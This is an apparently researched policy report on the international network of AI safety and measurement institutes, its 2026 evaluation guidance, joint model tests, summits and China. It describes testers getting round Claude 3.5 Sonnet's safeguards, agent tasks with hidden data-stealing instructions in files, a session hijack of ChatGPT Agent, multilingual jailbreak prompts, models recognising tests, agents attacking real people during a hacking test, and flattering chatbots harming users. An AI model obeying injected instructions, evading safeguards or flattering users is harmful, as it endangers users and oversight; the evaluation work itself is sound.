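The Network has no binding treaty, no budget of its own and no power to compel its members. At the launch, members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, but individual governments and private funders had pledged it separately. The total seems to include only the first year of South Korea's pledge of $7.2 million over four years. The largest first-year pledge, $3.8 million, came from USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025.

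When members arrived in San Francisco, they still had to discuss the network's governance and when it would meet. Their later work suggests that they act by agreement, and that a member who disagrees can stay out while the others go ahead. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* is "not binding on Network members" and lists nine supporters. The only member not listed is the United States, which had chaired the launch where members first outlined the agenda.

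American officials did attend the Vancouver meeting where the other members published that agenda, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States took no part in the joint test published there. Kenya was not on the Australian list of attendees. Letting members opt out keeps reluctant governments in the group, but it also means that a joint project can go ahead without the country where most frontier developers are based.

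Before the launch, *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, recommended a secretariat to run the Network's projects and meetings. Members could take turns hosting it, base it permanently in one country, or give it to an international organisation such as the OECD. An international organisation could provide steadier funding and bring in more countries, but it might respond slowly and pay less attention to frontier models.

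The members seem closest to taking turns as leader, since the lead passed from the United States to Britain, which describes itself as coordinator "in 2026". According to the article, each new host might change the agenda, and the group could lose experience at every handover. The network changed its name and its leader at the same meeting, but that doesn't show that Britain caused the new focus.

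### What the members agreed in February 2026

The discussions in San Diego led to a short consensus paper. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the paper's eight points of agreement and five open questions.

Some of the agreed points concern planning. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it and set up the model to suit that purpose. For example, they should look for a model's best performance if they want to know the worst that a criminal could do with it, but test it under ordinary conditions if they want to know how it will serve a hospital. They should also consider other languages and cultures.

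The members also agreed that evaluators should check the quality of their work even when money is short, for example by reading transcripts of what the model did. Results should include estimates of uncertainty and apply outside the test. For reporting, the members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

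Few scientists would object to any of this, which is partly why ten governments could agree to it. The most useful point is probably that a test's set-up should match its purpose. Otherwise, one institute could publish a model's best score and another its typical score, and ministers might think the findings conflicted.

The open questions were harder:

- Should every evaluation start from a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm?
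- What should evaluators do first when they lack time and money?
- Which methods and results should they share?
- How flexible should a standard report template be?
- How should they test a complete AI system, including its tools and safeguards, instead of the model alone?

According to the AI Security Institute, individual members had published answers to three of these questions by July. The French institute advised evaluators to ask what decision a test will inform and which result would change it, then to start with a quick test and go deeper only if it finds something. Singapore's institute recommended using realistic test environments and measuring both the result and how the system reached it. Canada's institute argued for openness about everything except dangerous details. These are national papers, so the other members haven't necessarily accepted them. No such paper addressed the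 questions about risk models and templates.

### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations of language models. In these tests software grades the answers, and often the grader is itself a language model. The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks, and it builds on a draft from NIST. An evaluator who follows it would work roughly in this order:

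1. **Define the objective.** Decide why the test is needed and exactly what it will measure. "Good at science" is too vague, but "able to answer graduate-level science questions" is something a tester can measure.
2. **Choose a benchmark.** Read some of the questions and check that they fit the objective. Avoid a benchmark on which all the leading models score so highly that it no longer separates them, and consider whether the questions have leaked into training data.
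3. **Design the procedure.** Score every model by the same rules. The instructions can differ between models if the aim is to find each one's best performance, because wording that suits one may hold another back.
4. **Draw out the ability.** Try different instructions and settings, and record every change. Record also whether safeguards were on and which company ran the model, since two providers can run the same model with different results.
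5. **Write the code and run it.** Begin with a few questions to catch mistakes. Label each version of the test and keep complete logs, because an average score can hide a fault.
6. **Look for problems.** Read transcripts for signs that the model found the answers online, refused harmless questions or recognised the test. Compare a sample of the automatic grades with human ones.
7. **Report the uncertainty.** Give a standard error or a confidence interval with each score.

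In Step 4, the Network recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the questions for tuning the instructions, and the other 20–30% for the final score. It considers failing to keep the tuning and final data separate one of the most common and serious mistakes in this kind of work.

For example, a tester might have 404 questions on first aid. She explores with 4, tunes on 300 and holds back 100. She then tries ten versions of the instructions on the tuning set. We can isolate the effect of luck by assuming that all ten versions are equally good and that the model's true score with each is 70%.

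Each tuning score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 300), or about 2.6 percentage points. The best of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the winning version will score about 74%. If she reported that figure, she would overstate the model's ability by four points without being dishonest. The real error would be somewhat smaller, because scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together. The 100 locked-away questions played no part in choosing the winner, so its score on them will on average be the correct 70%.

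That final score is less precise, however. With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.6 points and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%, so a score of 76% from another institute on a different 100 questions would be compatible with hers. With 2,004 questions, she could tune on 300 and keep 1,700 for the end, which would narrow the interval to about 68–72%. This fits the guidance, because its percentages are only a rule of thumb and the number of tuning questions matters more than their share.

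Evaluators will find the guidance practical, but it leaves out much of what safety institutes worry about. It doesn't cover AI agents in any depth, and it omits attempts to break a model's safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave, studies of whether a model helps a novice more than an internet search would, and how to interpret results. Guidance on automated question sets would have done little to prevent the UK institute's agents from attacking real people during a test of hacking ability, though such sets are a sensible place for new evaluators to start. The members planned to work on agents next.

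### Two accounts of the same Network

In 2024 the UK and US governments described the Network in similar terms. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* gave its purpose as the "safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI". The US government hoped to address pressing problems in AI safety and avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation".

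By December 2025 the UK government was emphasising trust as a condition for using AI. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, ministers linked shared testing to public trust, and trust to new jobs and business growth. Narayan, the minister for AI, wanted to "make trust the foundation of progress". Safety appeared in the announcement only as part of the Network's old name.

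The American account emphasized national interests more openly. NIST said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. It credited CAISI with founding the group in November 2024, seven months before the institute had that name, and pointed out that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

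These aims can coexist when the subject is how to split a set of questions. A British official who wants businesses to trust AI and an American official who wants the world to use American methods could both be happy with guidance based on a NIST draft. They would find it harder to agree on a test for political bias, or on how dangerous a model must be before its developer should withhold it. Kenya and Japan have more reason to care whether a testing method works in Swahili or Japanese than whether it reflects American values.

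### From shared practice to formal standards

The Network's guidance is voluntary. A formal standard has more influence, because customers can write it into contracts and governments can refer to it in law. CSIS noted that the G7's code of conduct for AI developers calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without a technical definition of either. A standard also gives regulators a common measure, so countries could require different levels of robustness using the same test.

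*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three ways for institutes to help write such standards. It rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely people would accept the results, and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
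| The countries that signed the Seoul text write standards together | High | Low | High | Partly followed through the Network |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Not followed by the Network, which excludes China |
| Institutes advise the existing global standards committee | Low | High | Low | No published Network standard from this route |

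The global committee is a joint body of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. When Fort wrote, it had 39 participating members and 26 observers, and had published 31 AI standards. A safety institute can't join directly, because one national standards body normally represents each country. The institute would have to advise that body, or persuade it to nominate one of the institute's experts to a working group. Members must approve a proposal before drafting begins, and they typically revise a standard every five years. A standard from 2021, before ChatGPT, would only now be due for revision. Many of the standards are also behind a paywall.

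The Network has followed the first model most closely. Its membership is nearly the same as the list of Seoul signatories, and Fort thought such a group would be especially good at setting standards for measurement and testing. She also expected it to agree on safety thresholds, but its members have so far written guidance on how to measure, not on which results are too dangerous.

Fort suggested that the small group could write a standard first and then submit it to the global committee. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, similarly describes formal standard-setting as slow and the Network as a place to develop common practice. Submitting standards to the committee would suit some parts of the July guidance better than others. The rule about separate data sets will probably still be sound in five years, so a committee could safely adopt it, but a list of recommended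 benchmarks would be out of date before the committee finished its meetings.

The Network's guidance may come into use sooner in Europe. It notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to hold up under real conditions. A developer could use the guidance to show that its tests meet these requirements. The EU AI Office, a member of the Network, could encourage this without waiting for the global committee. However, the code is meant for the most serious risks, for which a developer would also need tests of agents and safeguards.

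### A retreat, or a task small enough to finish?

Critics see the new name as part of a wider move away from safety. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain changed its policy to match new American priorities. *Position* (2026), a more cautious paper on the limits of testing a model's behaviour, finds that each change of name had a separate cause, but that all moved in the same direction, away from checking for catastrophic risks before release.

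The Network's record partly supports this reading. In 2024 its members worked on assessing risks and on harmful images. The consensus paper and the 2026 guidance are about how to run a good test, whether or not the result relates to danger. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had urged members in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to seek agreement on safety frameworks, the plans in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. That would have forced governments to discuss which risks were unacceptable, and the members chose an easier subject.

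*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls the Network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal" because the United States withdrew from joint testing. This is a fair criticism of the Network's joint testing, but too strong as a description of all its work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, found no joint exercise later than July 2025, so the other nine members had apparently not published a later one without the United States. In the Network's other work, the United States hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied the draft on which the guidance builds. It also tested Kimi K3 with the United Kingdom in July 2026, though outside the Network.

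The more charitable interpretation is that members narrowed the task to something they could all accept. *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, presents the change as an effort to keep testing methods up to date with the technology. All ten members stayed, including the United States, whose administration disliked the word "safety", and they finished their first guidance within eight months. Much of that guidance is also useful for testing dangerous abilities. For example, a tester measuring whether a model can help with a cyber-attack needs to record whether safeguards were on and check whether the model recognised the test.

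The members gave up some of their stated ambition, but they had never had the power to act on it. Losing the joint tests probably matters more, because guidance alone can't show whether two institutes following it would get the same result. The planned work on agents will show more about the new approach than the network's name does. Members will have to decide whether this work covers hacking and sabotage, on which their governments keep the most secrets, or only how reliably an agent completes ordinary office work.

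## What did the joint tests by several countries find?

Governments published the results of five joint tests of AI models between November 2024 and July 2025. The UK and US institutes ran two, on models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet released. The Network ran the other three, mostly on models that anyone could already download, because its members wanted to learn how to test together.

### Two tests before release

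The first joint test was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. Their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. Both developers received the findings before releasing their models.

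Each institute chose its own tasks and ran them itself, so the testing was more parallel than joint. MLex put "joint" in quotation marks in its 2024 headline, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results*.

The table gives each new model's score, with the best score by a comparison model in brackets.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
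| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

An apprentice task requires the skills of someone with one to three years of experience in cybersecurity. In the machine-learning test, 100% represented the largest improvement people had achieved.

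Only the US institute published its biology results. Both models did about as well as earlier ones on multiple-choice research questions, and Sonnet usually scored well below human experts. When the testers gave Sonnet software for analysing biological data, it sometimes beat the experts. Both institutes routinely got round Sonnet's safeguards using publicly known methods, and the British institute also used some of its own.

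o1 beat every comparison model on the American hacking challenges but lost to Sonnet on the British ones. Chance may explain much of this difference. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave o1's American score a standard error of 8 percentage points in their technical report, and there were only 13 British apprentice tasks, so each was worth nearly 8 points. The tasks also differed, and the American set included three cryptography problems that only o1 solved. The report also gives two figures for o1's British score, 46% in its summary and 36% in its results.

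The UK institute's score for Sonnet on apprentice tasks also changed, from 36% in November to 46% in December, with a set of 47 challenges each time. The published overviews don't explain the change. The testers may have changed the number of attempts or the software around the model, but a reader who saw only the two figures might have thought Sonnet had improved.

The o1 report seems to be the last that the two institutes published together on an unreleased model, though they continued to cooperate. NIST credited security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to joint research by the US and UK institutes, and in July 2026 the two institutes assessed Kimi K3 after its release. The UK institute also continued to test unreleased models.

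### The Network's three exercises

The Network's exercises grew from a trial with school mathematics problems into tests of AI agents in nine languages.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and Japan for languages, UK for hacking | Singapore for leaks and fraud, UK for hacking |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models in each strand |
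| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for leaks and fraud |
| Main tasks | Mathematics, reading and a multilingual test | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | 156 agent tasks per language and 119 hacking challenges |
| Trials | Settings varied by institute | One run per language, ten attempts per hacking task | One run per language, ten attempts per hacking challenge |
| Scoring | Automatic, against known answers | One AI grader, checked by people | Two AI graders, checked by people |

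According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that the mathematics and reading tests were probably too easy to show differences between good models, but used them anyway to study the process of testing. The American team ran the multilingual test and found that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

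For the second exercise, members wrote or checked translations of prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that people judged, on average, 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Safeguards were weakest against attempts to get round them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of these prompts.

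The models did not always score highest in English. On privacy, their English answers scored about 8 and 14 points lower than those in their best other language. In several languages, models also gave a warning but then provided some of the harmful instructions anyway.

The UK led separate hacking tests of Mistral Large. Its team ran 40 challenges ten times in each of two languages, for 800 attempts, and made another 130,000 attempts on 13,000 French prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives lessons about method from this work but no success rates.

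The third exercise, published on 17 July 2025, tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task about fraud or leaked information. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data. The rest were innocent requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a list of messages when one of them included a password.

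The larger model passed about 46% of these tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These scores are far below those of the second exercise, but the gap doesn't measure the difference in safety between agents and chatbots, because the exercises used different models and tasks, and an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't complete it. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks ended in technical failure.

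A lack of skill could also make a model look safer. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the hacking tests (see also the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The two models solved roughly 68% and 57% of the challenges in an easier set under one group of settings, but only about 11% and 8% in a harder set. The choice of set affected the results more than anything else the testers varied.

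### Why the same model gets different scores

The school mathematics test is the best example, because the institutes found out exactly what had gone wrong. Singapore initially scored Llama at 89.9%, while the UK scored it at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. All three had asked the model to reason in steps and shown it eight solved problems, which were the same for Singapore and the US.

Suppose one of the questions is: "A baker makes 12 trays of 15 rolls and sells 130. How many are left?" The model multiplies 12 by 15 to get 180, then subtracts 130 to get 50.

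1. One institute limits the length of the reply, and the model runs out of space just before it writes "50". The software marks the question wrong.
2. Another allows enough space. The model writes "50 rolls are left, enough for 5 customers", but the software takes the last number as the answer. It records 5 and marks this wrong too.
3. A third allows enough space and looks for the answer in the right place. The software marks it correct.

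Although the rolls are invented, the teams found these causes in their actual tests. They shared their code, read the model's replies, and traced the differences to length limits and the way their software extracted answers. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, a gain of 63 correct answers per 1,000, although the model had not changed.

Institutes can still disagree after they have fixed such faults. The table gives examples from the o1 test and the Network's three exercises.

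| What differed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Llama scored 73.3 on reading with basic British instructions, 77.5 with basic instructions and four examples from Singapore, and 82.7 with detailed American ones that asked it to reason first |
| Number of attempts | o1 solved 34.5% of the American hacking challenges per attempt, but 45% at least once in ten attempts |
| Temperature, which controls randomness | One agent's average score fell by about 39% as the setting rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other's changed little |
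| Tools | Agents that lost their Python tool mostly found a way round, but produced and read far more text |
| Translation | Some tools failed because a translator had changed a name in the task but not in the tool |
| Grader | An AI grader disagreed with people about 18.9% of Japanese answers in the second exercise |

The number of attempts matters because a challenge that a model solves once in ten tries counts as a tenth of a solved challenge in its average but as a whole one in its best-of-ten score. Best-of-ten is a sensible measure for hacking, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked and try again. The average is more useful to a patient asking a chatbot about a dose of medicine, who needs to know how often the first answer is right.

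Graders can disagree about values as well as facts. In one test, a user with a lock of another person's hair asked whether it could be used for DNA testing. The model gave practical advice and a legal warning. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but a human grader rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the DNA testing.

Faulty tasks can also lower a score. In the third exercise, the instructions for one hacking challenge misnamed a file, which directly caused four of the ten attempts to fail. The testers also made mistakes in reporting. Seah and colleagues found that randomness affected the model they called E, but their closing summary names Model F instead.

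### What was worth knowing

Readers could learn little about particular products from the Network's results. Vij and colleagues named the two models in the second exercise but hid which model got which scores, and the report on the third named no models. A hospital choosing between Mistral and Gemma could not have used the results to pick the safer one.

The general finding that safeguards can be weaker outside English was more useful, and later work supports it. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small Llama model on 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. It recorded no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. If the true English rate had also been 9.3%, the chance of getting 75 safe answers in a row would have been about 1 in 1,500. But the study used machine translation for the prompts and an AI model to grade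 the answers, and the Network had found problems with both.

The findings about method were more useful, and members acted on some of them. After the first exercise, they agreed in advance on instructions for the hacking tests and ran the tests in the same software, which made the second exercise quicker to review. After the second, they added another AI grader and left the graders' verdicts off the sheet that human reviewers filled in, so that the verdicts wouldn't influence the reviewers. These changes were small, but they would also help a team testing a much more dangerous model.

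Adding a second AI grader did not solve the grading problem. In the third exercise, one grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Governments that want to test in these languages will have to hire people who speak them to grade the results.

Some lessons about testing methods also became dated. In 2025, doubling the limit on how much text agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (small pieces of text), barely raised their success rate. One of the models tended to stop early, and the other often repeated itself until it reached the limit. Seah and colleagues had warned that stronger models might behave differently. Given the AI Security Institute's later results with higher limits, a tester who used the 2025 limit now could miss something serious.

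### Did the tests change anything?

There is no public evidence that any of the five tests delayed a release. The UK and US institutes bypassed Sonnet's safeguards before its launch, but Anthropic still released it. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* cites the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts. Releasing Sonnet was probably reasonable, since other models had similar weaknesses and Sonnet's hacking scores were close to theirs. The institutes also said that their o1 results should not be used to judge whether the model was safe to release.

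The two institutes' later work clearly changed safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. The testers could combine these flaws with an attack on the AI model itself to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

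From May 2025 the UK institute tested OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, with meetings about once a week. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, the company changed some product settings, improved how it enforced its rules and retrained some of the systems that look for dangerous requests. This account comes from OpenAI and naturally makes the partnership look good, but it describes specific faults and repairs. The company concluded that ongoing work of this kind could achieve more than a single test before a launch.

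The best-documented improvements therefore came from two institutes that each worked closely with a developer. Nobody has publicly linked the Network's exercises to a change in a particular model's safeguards or to a minister's decision about a particular model.

Critics can fairly say that the Network tested models too late to affect their release. When the first exercise began, Llama 3.1 had been public for about three months. Anyone could already download it, so a worrying result could not have kept it from people who might misuse it. It was still a strong model at the time, having ranked second of 67 at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B*, which now ranks it 169th of 248.

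The members' defence was that they first had to learn to measure the same thing. The mathematics test supports this, because three well-funded institutes differed by more than six points on school arithmetic due to their software. A disagreement between them about a dangerous model could therefore be hard to interpret. Public models also suited practice because members could share every reply without asking a developer's permission or revealing secrets.

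This is a good argument for the first exercise but a weaker one for stopping after the third. By July 2025 members had found many of the common faults, and the natural next step was to try the improved methods on a new model before its release. Two institutes with permission to access the model could have run the test and shared the method with the rest. Instead, the Network's next major product was the written guidance of July 2026.

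The exercises also spread testing skills less widely than the list of participants suggests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* records that the lead institutes ran the main tests each time, while Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Kenya went from checking Kiswahili answers in the second exercise to writing ten fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own system. The published records don't show whether Kenya wanted to run them itself. If it did, a few weeks of access and help with the software would probably have taught its staff more than marking another set of answers.

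## How do the institutes fit with summits, the United Nations and China?

No Chinese institute took part in any of the five joint tests, although China had signed the declaration at the first AI summit a year before the tests began. Unlike the institutes, summits and the United Nations can't test models themselves, but they include many governments outside the Network. The institutes share most of their work with far fewer governments.

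### What the four summits promised

Britain focused the Bletchley summit of November 2023 mainly on major risks from the most capable models, and invited China despite considerable controversy. Britain, the United States, China, 25 other countries and the EU signed the declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*). Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the summit and opened them soon afterwards. AI companies' promise to let governments test new models has not held up as well. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

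At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU said they would build a network of institutes, and they launched it within six months. Developers separately promised, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to write safety frameworks with risk thresholds at which they would act. Several have published frameworks, though outsiders can't easily check whether a company follows its own.

One Chinese company, Zhipu.AI, signed the commitments at the time, and two more joined at the next summit. An industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry also released a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. No treaty required the companies to sign, and Singer and colleagues think ideas about safety may spread between rivals more easily through voluntary steps like these than through formal agreements.

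France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Opinio Juris treats this as the moment when Britain's move towards American priorities became obvious. The British government said it refused because the text was too vague about global governance and national security. It renamed its institute three days after the summit.

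Access to AI was one of the main themes of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Many of the governments there had no frontier developer to regulate and wanted computing power, data and trained people. The institutes contributed mainly through the evidence in the second International AI Safety Report.

The summits were best at getting governments to start projects that a few of them could then finish, such as an institute, a report or a network. They were less successful at staying on the same subject when the host changed.

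### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments discuss it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the debut of both in Geneva in July 2026.

The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report found that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health harms. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing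 so would politicise the evidence.

All 193 member states could take part in the dialogue on 6 and 7 July, alongside companies, academics and civil society. It drew over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is awkward for the institutes, because the governments they most need to reach want help with capacity-building more than with safety. Teaching a ministry to run its own tests would serve both aims.

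The UN panel overlaps most with the International AI Safety Report. They have a chair in common and cover many of the same risks, so some duplication is likely. The panel has a better claim to speak for the world, while the older report has more contributors and a secretariat inside the UK institute. Neither tests models, so both depend on results from institutes, companies and universities. The panel will have less to review if governments keep more of those results secret.

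Testing methods are a more practical area of overlap. That same week, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a workshop on AI testing in Geneva, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body, invited organisations everywhere to pool their evaluation resources. The Network finished its own guidance about a fortnight later. If the two efforts develop separately, a developer could end up with two sets of scores that can't be compared.

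Neither UN body is guaranteed to last. The panel has a three-year remit, and the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues summarised remarks from a private meeting of experts, where several people thought the Geneva talks had gone fairly well but others found them abstract. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing bodies, like the conductor of an orchestra.

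### Britain's plan for the G20

On 22 September 2026 Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He offered Britain as an "honest broker", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence".

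Other governments were moving in Burnham's direction. In *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ*, an article on a Russian technology site, Darth Sahara (2026) reported that Australia had joined a call by 22 countries for compulsory checks before a model is launched, independent evaluation and the sharing of data on serious incidents. The call set no common rules or penalties.

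At a meeting in North Carolina on 2 September, ministers from all the G20 members had just backed a US-led preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Britain's plan can probably fit within this if existing bodies do the checking, but a new global inspectorate would be much harder to reconcile with it.

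The pledge became more specific on 30 November. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
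4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The UK institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He told MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Byrne, the MP who questioned him and published the transcript, asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him that governments needed to intervene.

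The timetable is short, because Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). The Network's ten members, who mostly trust one another, took about eight months to finish voluntary guidance on automated question sets. Agreement in the G20 will probably be harder, because it includes China and Russia and the third guardrail concerns access to companies' secrets. A short statement of principles by November 2027 is plausible, but a working system of checks is much less so.

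### The American position

Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both the United States and China. The American government does discuss AI abroad. It sent a White House adviser to Geneva, where she spoke about adoption and economic growth, and it leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that want secure supplies of chips and minerals. But it objects to international rules that might slow American companies, and Trump would rather let those companies largely police themselves under the White House accord.

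Burnham has tried to make agreement easier by calling his principles "guardrails", a word he credited to Trump. The second principle, on reporting incidents, may be the best place to start. American agencies had already asked developers for much the same thing in October, so the United States would mainly be agreeing that other governments should be told about incidents too.

The United States has also begun talking to China directly. Earlier talks in Geneva in 2024 achieved little, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted an end to chip export controls. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce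 urgent AI risks* (2026).

In September the U.S. and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a regular dialogue, with a meeting planned for November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's state news agency called it a dialogue on AI and said there would also be a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

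An incident channel needs technical staff at both ends. If Beijing reported that an AI agent had escaped a company's control, American officials would have to work out quickly whether the same thing could happen with American models. The US institute could help with that, but it is less clear who would do the equivalent work in China.

### China's counterpart

The nearest Chinese equivalent of a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders launched at a side event of the Paris summit. It has eight founding members:

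- two universities, Tsinghua and Peking
- two research bodies linked to the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- three research institutes in Shanghai and Beijing: the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation

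CnAISDA is a coordinator, like the French and Canadian institutes, but has fewer resources. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget. Its website was only in English, and its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not appear to test models itself, though several of its members did. Some of those tests covered dangers that Western institutes also test for, such as advice on making chemical weapons. Others covered output that might harm China's image.

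The association's place in the state is unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who publicly champions it, said only that it had been "established with government support". Others involved with it also have influence with officials. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has received a public letter of praise from Xi. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

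Some of these people are worried about extreme risks. Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. But Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported CnAISDA mostly to secure a place in international discussions, since its priority at home was economic growth. CnAISDA's name also reflects both priorities, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

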